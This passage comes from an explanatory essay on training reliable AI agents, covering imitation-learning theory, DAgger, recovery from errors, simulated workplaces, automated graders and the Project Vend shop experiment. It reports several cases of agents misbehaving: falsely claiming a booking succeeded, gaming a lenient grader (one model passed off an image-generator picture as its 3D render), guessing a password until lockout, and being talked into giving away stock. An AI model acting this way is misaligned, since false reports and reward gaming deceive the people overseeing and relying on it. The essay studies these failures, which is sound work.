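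The first part of his forecast looks reasonable so far. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 forum post based on one user's experience, reports that newer models make better use of saved notes, though not all of them do. When a note had nothing to do with the task, Claude ignored it, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In June, Patel was still calling continual learning the next big breakthrough.

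### Finding the gaps and filling them

Preparation might also work without any leap in general ability. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), a blog post, argues that much of the progress credited to better algorithms comes from better training data. This conclusion made its author slightly more doubtful about rapid progress. Paying specialists to demonstrate every skill for every job would be slow and extremely expensive. It resembles the earlier effort to build expert systems, in which programmers tried to write down specialists' knowledge as rules.

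One reader accepted the description but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. An AI company can find a valuable skill its models lack, build data or practice environments for it, include them in the next big training run, and repeat. The reader thought this might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models remained far less efficient learners than people. Each new skill might also need less training than the last, and AI could build more of the environments itself. But the reader wasn't sure which view was right, and wanted to know what it would cost to do for every major job what AI companies were doing for mathematics and coding.

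In *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to help people build good practice environments gradually, and saw no reason to expect that it would suddenly become able to build them by itself within the following year. But he also rejected Patel's claim that reinforcement learning can't work as human learning does. He argued that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that an AI could learn in the same way from a colleague's comments and its own judgement of the result.

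The two weaknesses Greenblatt named in his reply to Patel, poor self-checking and slow learning, are almost the same as Cotra's. Self-checking is hard to train because an agent rewarded whenever it judges its own booking to be correct can earn the reward by judging leniently. Slow learning means that agents need many examples, and Greenblatt expected developers to make up for this in ways such as building many practice environments and using more computing power where feedback is scarce. On his account, an agent could become excellent at a job while still learning much more slowly than the person who did it before.

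Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025) that employers often wait years before a new employee is worth the cost, and pay for expensive mistakes in the meantime, while hardly anyone has put that much effort into training an AI for one position. He also thinks most computer work divides into short pieces that are easy to check. Patel's example was an agent that does a small firm's taxes, where hours might pass before anyone knew whether the result was right. Mowshowitz answered that developers could train the agent separately on finding receipts, sorting expenses and navigating menus, and that it could ask the taxpayer about strange cases, as an accountant does.

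This works well for travel up to a point. A developer can check separately whether the agent read the dates, applied the price limit and entered the name correctly. But the agent can do all of this and still book the wrong flight, for instance because the cheapest one permitted lands an hour after the meeting starts. Someone has to think of comparing the arrival time with the meeting time before training can include that check.

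### No mistakes, or only a few

Very few people claim that an agent could become reliable without making any mistakes on real work. Krueger allows for some training on the job. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reproduces a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, who pointed out that even his scenario relies on experience from deployment. In that scenario, developers update the model every week, and later every day, with a growing share of data from real work.

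Cotra worried that companies might develop a flexible, general system almost entirely through simulated practice and "internal deployment", meaning use inside the AI company. Internal use can still cause real losses, such as when an agent deletes a colleague's files, although no customer is harmed. An AI company can therefore collect many deployment errors before the public sees the product, but they will mostly be errors in software and research, because the company employs far more programmers than, for example, travel agents.

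The claim to test is therefore that preparation can make the remaining mistakes few and minor. For a travel company, that would mean an agent whose failure rate is acceptable on the first day and that then needs a few corrections from each client.

*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports an encouraging result on a real task. An AI agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, making two errors, one of which required a person to step in. The research group includes leading defenders of the speed limit. But this was a single task, and a developer can usually correct a rejected app and resubmit it. Publishing one app is also weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed over a hundred.

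### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, members of both camps attended a two-day workshop where they tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed. That November they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, with Narayanan, Kapoor and Kokotajlo among the authors. They agreed that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably handle a request like "book me a flight to Paris" on an ordinary website.

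They meant reliable in the way a human travel agent is. A person might choose a flight at an inconvenient hour but won't send the customer to London by accident. An AI agent might get distracted by the website for no obvious reason, fail to book anything, and then report that it had booked the flight. They attributed this unreliability mainly to the long tail of errors, the many different failures that are each rare. They expected AI to be reliable enough to be useful where people can reasonably check its work.

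This is weaker than a prediction that agents will fail, but it is still striking that the optimists signed it, since they thought AI would more likely than not automate AI research within a decade. Cotra's account of company strategy may explain how they could hold both views. She feared that companies would put little effort into building a great personal assistant, because it is hard now and would be much easier after AI had sped up its own development. In that case, reliable flight booking would come late and then improve quickly, without years of botched bookings.

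The camps do disagree about what happens next. The *AI 2027* authors expected these flaws to be fixed at some point, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would probably take much longer. They also disagreed about AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that developers can't build it in a laboratory and will need a feedback loop with the real world. One reader of the Asterisk statement asked them whether they really thought it extremely unlikely that an agent would learn complex travel booking from 10 examples instead of 10,000. That question, and several others that divide the camps, are matters of fact:

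- How much does practice on games, code and simulated offices reduce the real-world data that an agent needs for a different job?
- If an agent gets better at noticing its mistakes in one kind of work, does it also notice more of them in work it has never practised?
- How quickly is sample efficiency improving, if it is improving at all?
- How much of what an employee knows about a particular company can an agent learn by reading, watching and asking?
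- How many kinds of failure appear only in real use, and how often must each one happen before the agent stops repeating it?

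## How far expert demonstrations can take an agent

Expert demonstrations are an attractive way to prepare an agent because it can study them without causing anyone to lose a case or miss a flight. They also suit jobs where nobody can write a program to grade the result.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains the agent only to predict the expert's next action. For a booking agent, the situation *s* is the traveller's request, the current screen and the steps so far. Training minimises the sum of −log π(*a*|*s*) over the recorded steps, where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the agent gives to the expert's action *a* in situation *s*. The data contain only situations that the expert reached.

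### Why one slip leads to another

An experienced travel agent rarely enters a return date that falls before the departure, so recordings of her work rarely show this problem or how to fix it. If an AI agent trained on these recordings mistypes a date, it reaches a screen unlike the ones it studied, where it is more likely to make another mistake. That mistake takes it even further from what the recordings cover, a problem researchers call compounding error.

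Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of compounding error can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and each step costs between 0 (right) and 1 (as wrong as possible). Let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the agent's error rates at each step in the situations the expert reaches, and let ε be their average, so that they add up to ε*T*. Until its first mistake the agent does what the expert would do, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most the error rate for that step. In the worst case the agent never recovers, and it pays the full cost at that step and every later one, *T* − *t* + 1 steps in all. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

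ε₁*T* + ε₂(*T* − 1) + … + ε*ₜ*(*T* − *t* + 1) + …

No bracket is larger than *T*, so the total is at most *T* times the sum of the error rates, which is ε*T*².

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of slipping at each step until its first slip, and gets every step wrong after that. On a 50-step task it makes about 11 wrong steps on average. On a 100-step task it makes about 37, more than three times as many for twice the length. If each slip spoiled only one step, the agent would average half a wrong step on the shorter task and one on the longer.

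This is a worst case, and a language model has some protection against it. Its pretraining data included a great deal of text about dates, so it may interpret the website's error message correctly even if no demonstration included one. But language-model agents still drift away from the experts they copy. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, studied models trained to fix software by copying Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They converted the history of each run into numbers that represent its content, then measured the distance between the trained models' histories and Claude's. The distance fell slightly until about the tenth turn, rose sharply until about the thirtieth, and kept rising after that.

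### Correcting the agent's own mistakes

One remedy is to ask the expert about the situations the agent gets into. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) called their version DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer trains an agent on ordinary demonstrations and lets it attempt the task. An expert then reviews the attempt and records what she would have done at each point, including the points the agent reached by mistake. The developer adds her answers to the data, retrains the agent on all of it, and repeats the process. In the early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions herself so that a poor agent doesn't spend the whole attempt lost.

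The improvement depends on how much damage one mistake can do. Let ε now be the agent's error rate in the situations it reaches, and let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Suppose the agent does the whole task, then the expert takes over for the last step, then for the last two, and so on until she does all of it. Each change replaces one of the agent's decisions with one of hers, and lowers the total cost by at most *u* times the probability that the agent would have decided wrongly. Over *T* changes, these reductions add up to at most *u*ε*T*, so the agent's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most that amount.

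If an expert can correct any mistake within a few steps, *u* is small and the total damage from the agent's mistakes grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². An expert can correct a wrong date, for example, until the agent pays. If nobody can undo the damage, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than the one for plain cloning. The guarantee also requires that the agent be able to imitate the expert well in all these situations at once, and the proof assumes that the training penalty is strongly convex, which is generally not true for neural networks. DAgger is therefore well motivated for language models but comes with no firm guarantee.

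In DAgger, the agent has to make its own mistakes, because an expert can't predict all the odd situations the agent will get into. But it can make them before deployment, for example by mistyping dates on a copy of an airline's website, where the errors don't affect real bookings.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tried the method on small language models that fix software. At each turn, either the student or a larger teacher model, chosen at random, acted, and the teacher always recorded what it would have done. The teacher acted less often as training went on. Lauffer and colleagues used a simpler arrangement, in which the student started each task and the teacher took over at a random point and finished it. They trained the student only on the teacher's part, and only if the repair passed the software's tests. Both groups measured results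 on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from public software projects.

| Student model | Before this training | Ordinary demonstrations | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 4 billion weights | 11.2% | 22.9% | 27.3% |
| Li and colleagues, 8 billion weights | 7.7% | 23.4% | 29.8% |
| Lauffer and colleagues, 32 billion weights | 31.2% | 36.0% | 40.0% |

The comparison in the last row is especially informative because the two versions of the student learned from nearly equal amounts of data. One learned from 3,000 ordinary demonstrations, and the other from 2,000 ordinary demonstrations and 961 corrections. Corrections added four to six percentage points in all three cases. This gain is useful, but these students still failed on most of the bug reports, and the best current models are far more capable.

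### Whether longer tasks need more demonstrations

For more than a decade, the ε*T*² bound was a standard argument against relying on plain cloning for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weakened this argument by considering whole attempts instead of single steps. Let ρ be the probability that the agent departs from the expert's actions anywhere in the task, and let *R* be the most the whole task can be worth. The agent loses nothing when it does everything the expert would do, so its average loss is at most *R*ρ, a formula that doesn't include the length of the task.

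What remains is to find how many demonstrations it takes to make ρ small. Foster and colleagues proved that if training uses the −log π penalty on *n* demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected loss is at most

8*R* log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

where |Π| is the number of different agents that the training could produce. A developer who doubles the number of demonstrations halves this limit, whether the task takes 50 steps or 500.

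Slips still matter on long tasks. An agent that slips on 1% of steps departs from the expert in 40% of 50-step attempts and 63% of 100-step attempts. But a longer demonstration also contains more steps to learn from. Under the right conditions, training on the same number of longer demonstrations lowers the error rate per step enough to compensate.

Those conditions are demanding. The agent must use the same weights at every step, as language models do, and the expert must always do the same thing in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary, the guaranteed loss shrinks only with the square root of *n*. The agent must also be able to copy the expert exactly, which is doubtful for office work. For example, a travel agent may book the later flight because the client phoned that morning, and an AI agent that sees only the screen can't reproduce such choices, however many recordings it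 studies.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can beat plain cloning in every case. They tested their theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that longer tasks didn't make the imitator worse. But they warn that consulting the expert may still help in practice, for instance when the agent can't represent the expert's behaviour exactly. The gains from corrections in software repair suggest that they were right.

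Theory also gives a much more pessimistic result for machines that move. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies actions that are amounts, such as a steering angle. An agent can learn to copy a choice from a list exactly, but it can only approximate an amount. The paper proves that the agent's error while acting can then exceed its error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step enlarged a deviation by 20%, for example, an error of one millimetre would grow to about nine metres in 50 steps.

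This can happen even when the machine is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away on its own. The demonstrations don't show the agent exactly how the machine responds to other actions. They may fit two machines that need different corrections, and a correction that steadies one can make the other swerve. The proof covers agents whose actions change smoothly with the current situation and include at most a simple kind of randomness. Simchowitz and colleagues found that more complicated agents can avoid the problem, for example by planning several actions at a time and carrying them out without checking in between. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also make plain cloning safe. But if the machine is unstable, in some cases no method can succeed from recordings alone.

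A booking agent chooses among buttons, dates and words, so its work is much closer to the case Foster and colleagues studied. The exponential result is more relevant to robots and to cars that learn to steer by imitation.

### How many slips an agent repairs

Flawless demonstrations help an agent make fewer mistakes, but they contain no examples of fixing mistakes for it to copy. A booking agent with a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 50 steps succeeds in about 60% of its attempts if it fixes none of its mistakes, and in about 95% if it fixes nine in ten. To reach 95% without fixing any, it would have to make mistakes a tenth as often.

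A recovery rate of nine in ten is optimistic for the agents that researchers have measured. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded attempts at web and desktop tasks. Two language models looked for errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents recovered without help from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. If the booking agent recovered at that rate, about 78% of its attempts would succeed. On desktop tasks, recovery rates for three models ranged from 46% to 66%, while an agent that used GPT-5 on websites recovered from only 33% of its errors. Newer models may recover more often.

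An expert can also demonstrate how to recover from mistakes. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) let a small model fail at tasks on a computer's command line and saved the computer's state after each failure. A stronger model then tried to finish the task from there. It was told that the previous attempt had failed but had to work out why. Xie and colleagues kept about 10,000 successful rescues and trained the small model on 6,000 of them, which raised its score on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 test from 20.2% to 25.8%. They didn't report a version trained on the same number of ordinary demonstrations from the same teacher, so some of the gain may come from copying a better model rather than from learning to recover.

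Combining recovery with reinforcement learning produced a larger gain. Whenever the agent failed, the training system could restart it from the failure and let it make 16 separate attempts to recover. The final score was 34.8%, compared with 28.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Even so, the agent recovered from no more than 32% of errors in four of the five categories that Xie and colleagues defined. The exception was command misuse, which the computer often reports at once.

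Recordings of repairs also go out of date. As an agent improves, it stops making some of the mistakes in the recordings and starts making new ones. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) gives this as a reason to produce new corrections throughout training. Its method takes each failed attempt, adds a diagnosis of the error, and has the current version of the agent try again. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75% on a test of using software tools over several turns. A company therefore can't buy one library of corrections and use it for every future version of its agent, but it can still produce the new corrections before release.

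### Imitation and reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks

A booking agent will meet websites and requests that no demonstration covered. The influential paper *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared how well supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual name for training a language model on demonstrations, and reinforcement learning (RL) prepare models for unfamiliar cases. In one test, models had to navigate using images. Those trained on demonstrations seemed to memorise the rules they trained on and did poorly when the rules changed, while those trained with reinforcement learning did better. But the models still needed demonstrations before reinforcement learning, because without them their answers didn't have a stable format.

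Research on robots supports the same conclusion. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier study in which robots that learned by reinforcement succeeded in about 75% of attempts under unfamiliar conditions, and robots that learned by imitation in 55%. Under familiar conditions, the figures were 94% and 78%. When the later study repeated the training, its imitation-trained robots beat the published figure but still did clearly worse than the reinforcement-trained ones. At least part of the original gap therefore came from how well the researchers had done the imitation training.

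*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT (2026)* raises this objection more generally. In some of the comparisons that favoured reinforcement learning, the imitators were trained only briefly or on demonstrations of uneven quality, and many of the comparisons used small or early models. Others measured whether training damaged a model's old abilities rather than whether it taught the model something that carries over. The slogan is too simple, though it may still describe how developers' imitation training usually turns out.

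Reinforcement learning has trouble with unfamiliar settings too. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents improved substantially on new tasks in the environment where they had practised, but less reliably in environments they had never seen. Reinforcement learning also has very little to reward when an agent almost never succeeds. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-weight model's score only from 11.2% to 11.6%, while plain cloning doubled it. The comparison favours cloning, which had 2,338 training tasks rather than 293, but it illustrates why developers usually start with demonstrations.

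Reinforcement learning seems to add largely the ability to recover from mistakes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed a small model in identical situations before and after such training. They used a programming test and a simple game called FrozenLake because they could score each step in both. The trained version chose the better action in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the game situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, the figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After such a mistake, the trained version finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original.

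Flawless demonstrations don't show an agent how to recover from mistakes. Reinforcement learning can teach this, so the two methods work well together. But recovery takes extra steps, and Zhu and colleagues found that the advantage of reinforcement learning shrank or disappeared when they allowed the agent only a few turns. It also doesn't help with mistakes that nobody can undo, such as paying for the wrong non-refundable ticket. Avoiding those depends mostly on the quality of a single decision, which reinforcement learning did not improve in these tests.

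### Trying the wrong button

An agent can also learn from its own mistakes when nobody can score them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, illustrate their approach with a flight-booking agent. With plain imitation, the agent would see only successful bookings, but here it also sees what happens when it enters an invalid date or presses a different button.

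The procedure starts from ordinary demonstrations. At each step in a recording, the agent tries several actions other than the expert's and records what the environment shows next. Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of learning from the results. In one, the agent learns to predict the next screen, such as the error message after an invalid date, before it goes back to copying the expert. In the other, the agent compares the outcomes, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and then trains on the explanation and the expert's action.

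Both methods beat plain imitation with all three small models tested and in all eight environments, but the gains varied considerably. For a model with 8 billion weights, explanations raised the success rate from 17.2% to 32.2% on TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips within constraints. Predicting the next screen raised the success rate from 47.3% to 58.6% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. On a harder test of using websites, both methods raised it only from 4.9% to 8.5%.

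Early experience also helped in unfamiliar conditions. After plain imitation, the same model succeeded on 80.5% of ordinary household tasks in a text-based simulation but only 63.3% of unfamiliar ones. With practice at predicting outcomes, it reached 78.1% on the unfamiliar tasks. The method also needed fewer expert demonstrations. It beat plain imitation trained on the full set with only an eighth of the demonstrations on WebShop and half of them on the household tasks. When the researchers added reinforcement learning afterwards, the models with early experience still did best, while models that went straight to reinforcement learning without any demonstrations did worst.

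This is one of the more encouraging results for a developer who wants to avoid deployment errors. The agent learned from thousands of wrong actions, and nobody had to grade them. But it could take those actions only because the environments were artificial; on a live airline website, some alternatives to the expert's click would make a purchase.

### Paying people to demonstrate

In the studies of corrections and rescues, the expert was a stronger AI model, which can comment on 50,000 unusual situations without tiring. The developer of the most capable model has no better model to copy, so it must pay people to teach the skills its model lacks. Suppose a travel agent needs ten minutes to demonstrate a booking and 30 seconds to look at a screen and write down what she would do. A thousand demonstrations would take her about 167 hours. Commenting on every step of a thousand 50-step attempts,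 as DAgger requires, would take her about 417 hours, and she would have to start again when the next version of the AI agent made different mistakes. The work would shrink if she looked only at failed attempts, or if the AI agent asked for help only when unsure.

AI developers buy expert training data from companies such as Scale AI, where Lauffer and colleagues did their research on corrections. This suggests that developers expect the data to be worth its price, but it doesn't show that the data makes agents reliable. A developer might buy demonstrations just to get an agent to succeed sometimes, so that reinforcement learning has successes to reinforce. The size of an order also isn't evidence of how many demonstrations it would take to halve an agent's failure rate. To measure that, a developer would have to train otherwise identical agents on different amounts of data and compare their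 failure rates at the same job.

### What a recording leaves out

Demonstrations are best at teaching whatever appears in nearly all of them. A thousand recorded bookings contain a thousand examples of checking the policy before paying, and perhaps as many of sending a polite confirmation email. The software experiments show that an agent can learn such a procedure well without mastering the job. Before training, the 4-billion-weight model that Li and colleagues used submitted a finished repair for 52.1% of the bug reports. After plain cloning, it submitted one for 97.6%, but more than three-quarters of those repairs didn't fix the bug.

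Recordings of ordinary work are likely to miss rare problems. If a particular visa problem affects one trip in 10,000, there is only about a 10% chance that a thousand recordings include it even once. An expert can act out rare problems for the camera, but only the ones she thinks of. Ten staged examples of such a problem may be more useful than thousands of routine bookings.

The expert's reasons are harder to capture because a recording shows what she did but often not why. A language model can make up plausible reasons, but training on them can make an agent worse. Zhang and colleagues had a model explain the experts' actions without seeing where other actions would have led. Training on these explanations cut the model's success rate on WebShop from 47.3% to 25.0%. When it trained instead on explanations it had written after trying the alternatives, its success rate was 58.2%.

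Trying the alternatives can show an agent why an expert made a choice when the reason appears on the next screen, as it does when a shirt costs more than the customer's budget. It doesn't help when the reason lies outside the software, as with the lawyers who always fly home the night before a holiday. From the recordings alone, an agent can't tell whether they want to be home for the holiday or dislike flying in the morning. Unless somebody tells it, the agent could book the wrong flight the first time the two reasons call for different flights.

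## How well practice in simulation carries over to real work

An agent that learns by trial and error needs somewhere to make mistakes, and few airlines would let it practise on their live booking systems. Developers therefore use simulated environments, where the agent can also repeat the same booking many times. But an employer needs the agent to perform well on the real website, with real customers.

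### Building a workplace for an agent

A simulated workplace for a booking agent has a copy of the booking software, a grader, and usually a language model that plays the traveller, following instructions the agent can't see. It also needs a task and a starting state, such as a database in which the morning flight has four seats left and the traveller already holds an afternoon ticket. Mishra (2026) explains in *From RL to IRL*, based on work on computer-using agents at Amazon, that an agent learns little from tasks that are much too easy or much too hard.

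Experts build some of these environments by hand. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of office work, professionals spent five to ten days planning projects, doing the research and producing documents fit for a client. They made 33 "worlds" this way and wrote 480 tasks, each of which would take an experienced colleague an hour or two.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave most of this work to an AI agent, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes. The agent receives a type of task, such as planning a trip, and fills a database with relevant data, some of it from the internet. It writes tools, which are small programs for looking things up in the database. Next it writes an easy task, along with one program that solves it and another that checks the answer, and it rewrites the programs until the solution passes. Then it makes the task harder and updates both programs. The solving program can get information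 only through the tools, so another agent with the same tools could also find an answer.

One of these tasks is a three-day trip from Hangzhou in October 2025. The traveller doesn't want to repeat any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The limits are looser if the hotel is cheaper. Finding a suitable itinerary means searching through many combinations, but a short program can instantly check whether a proposed itinerary meets the conditions.

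DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. A task that the model solves 3% of the time has about a 95% chance of passing this filter (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), while a task that it solves once in a thousand attempts has about a 10% chance. The filter removes tasks that are impossible because of a faulty checking program, but it also removes most of the tasks that are hardest for the model.

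Other researchers have produced environments on a similar scale. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 of them, covering areas such as shopping, finance and travel, each with its own code and database. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model to simulate the software. When the agent searches for a flight, the model makes up a plausible reply. This let them create 6,800 environments without programming any of them, but the model might contradict its earlier replies, for example by selling the last seat on a flight twice, whereas an ordinary database would have a record of the first sale.

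### What the copy leaves out

In the Hangzhou task, the agent can look up hotels, restaurants, transport and the weather, then submit a plan, but it has no tool for making reservations. The trip begins on 1 October, the start of China's National Day holiday, when a real traveller would find many hotels full. An agent that practised on this task would never encounter a hotel selling out between the search and the payment.

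Mishra gave examples from training in which the developer did include such events. In an early run, an agent had to enter an expense and submit it. It typed the right amount and clicked the button, but its session had expired and a sign-in page appeared. The agent kept guessing the password until the website locked the account. In another run, the agent clicked a Submit button that belonged to an advertisement, then started entering personal details on the advertiser's site. The word "sponsored" was part of an image, so it was missing from the text description of the page that the agent received with each screenshot.

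These mistakes did little harm because they happened in training. In a later run, the agent recognised the advertisement and asked for help with the sign-in page, but we can't tell from one run how often it would do so. Mishra recommends adding slow pages, pop-ups, missing labels and shifting layouts to the practice environment. The agent should also have to deal with anything that goes wrong, whereas many training systems restart the attempt.

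Simulated people are often easier to work with than real ones. In Mishra's later run, another AI agent played the user, entered the correct password and gave control back. A real employee might be away or have forgotten the password. When DeepSeek tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service simulation τ-bench, it used its own model to play the customer. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 63.8% on airline tasks and 96.2% on telecoms tasks. A customer and an agent with the same weights may well interpret "a morning flight" the same way, so they are less likely to misunderstand each other than a person and an agent are.

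Grading is a more serious problem, because training reinforces whatever the grader accepts. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives unusually clear figures. The centre and the data company Scale AI run the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and has people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. They also built an automated judge, and adjusted it until it agreed with the human judges about the average success rate of four older models. On two newer models, it was far too generous:

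| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the automated judge approved every project that people accepted, people would have rejected 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it approved (11.65 of every 17.9) and 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects. If a developer used this judge as a grader, more than half of the rewards would go to bad work. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and produce a realistic picture from its 3D model. The 3D model was crude, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge would have to inspect the 3D file to notice this, and an AI judge that is bad at using the software may not do that.

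Actions in a simulation also have no lasting consequences unless the developer includes them in the score. Suppose an agent earns one point for a finished booking and nothing otherwise. To maximize its score, it should guess a password even with a 1% chance of being right, because asking for help earns nothing. If the score also penalizes mistakes in proportion to their cost, the employer's break-even calculation applies to each action. If a correct booking saves $15 and a wrong one loses $285, the agent should ask for help unless it is at least 95% sure. But the penalty applies only to mistakes that the grader can detect.

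### Transfer between simulations

Practice in synthetic environments improves agents on tasks they haven't practised. DeepSeek took a version of its model that hadn't yet had reinforcement learning and trained it only on synthetic tasks, such as planning invented trips. The model improved on τ²-bench and on two tests of using software tools, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, even though its training didn't include the environments or tools from those tests. Reinforcement learning on coding and search alone didn't improve those results.

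*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports something similar for much smaller models. After training on synthetic tasks in fully simulated environments, models with 8 and 14 billion weights matched or beat some with 32 billion. Reinforcement learning on an existing public collection of tool-use tasks produced no significant improvement, which the paper attributes to the collection's limited range of tools.

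τ²-bench, one of the tests that *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* calls "real-world", is also a simulation, with an invented airline and a simulated customer. The models therefore carried skills over from one simulation to another, and two simulations can share the same omissions. If customers are always cooperative in both, a high score on the second isn't evidence that the agent can handle a difficult customer.

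Castellani and colleagues come closer to testing transfer to real software. They trained several sizes of the language model Qwen3 on recorded attempts at their synthetic tasks, and the models improved on several tests, including some that used real online services. They conclude only that the skills "may transfer to some real environments". *QUEST* (2026) trained research agents entirely on synthetic tasks, and its largest model came close to or beat commercial agents on eight tests. Research is a relatively favourable case for transfer because the agent mostly reads and writes, and can go back to a source it misunderstood.

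The choice of training material can matter more than how closely it resembles the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases very similar to the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its misbehaviour on the test, even though giving advice is different from acting. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

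That study was about conduct rather than competence, so it doesn't prove that the same holds for booking flights. But it suggests that an agent could train on a thousand very accurate copies of one airline's website and learn little beyond that website. Practice at explaining to travellers why a cheap ticket is a bad idea might carry over more widely.

### Copies, live websites and a real shop

Researchers could measure how much a copied website differs from the real one by giving the same agent the same tasks on both, but most published scores don't allow this comparison. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that its computer-using agent succeeded on 58% of tasks in WebArena, which uses copied websites, and 87% in WebVoyager, which uses live ones, but it acknowledged that the WebVoyager tasks were simpler. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) then tested Operator, the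 product based on that agent, on a more varied set of 300 tasks on live websites, and it succeeded on 61%. The choice of tasks made at least as much difference as the choice between copied and live websites.

Agents have become much better at using computers since then. OpenAI's 2025 agent scored 38% on the original OSWorld, a test with ordinary desktop programs, while GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The two versions have different tasks, so the difference in scores isn't an exact measure of progress. Both versions run on virtual computers that testers can reset after every attempt.

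A small shop allows a better comparison, because Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has run one both in simulation and in reality. In the simulated version, Vending-Bench (2025), an agent runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It orders stock from suppliers by email and sets the prices. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, while a formula calculates how much customers buy from factors such as the price, the weather and the day of the week. In the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. Claude's worst run ended with less money than it started with.

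In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran an experiment called Project Vend, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It didn't accept a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. It also gave discounts to Anthropic employees, who were almost all of its customers, largely because they asked.

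The two experiments used different models, and one month in one office is a tiny sample. But the discounts have a simple explanation. Vending-Bench simulated customers with a formula that couldn't ask for discounts, so an agent could do well there without learning to refuse them.

Anthropic later gave the shop newer models, better records of what each item had cost, and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses became rare. A version at the Wall Street Journal did much worse. Reporters persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation. In November 2025, Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, a simulation that draws on the company's experience with real machines. It includes suppliers who try to overcharge, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

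In this small example, real mistakes made later practice more realistic. They cost perhaps a few thousand dollars, and any agent can now practise avoiding them. Mishra describes the same process at Amazon, which finds failures with help from internal users and a few partner companies, then adds them to the training.

### Requests that leave things out

The Hangzhou traveller asks the agent to make sure each hotel is in the city where the traveller will be staying that day. No real customer would bother to say this. Requests in automatically graded tasks are much longer than real ones because they tend to state every requirement. Otherwise, the agent could fail for breaking a rule it had no way of knowing.

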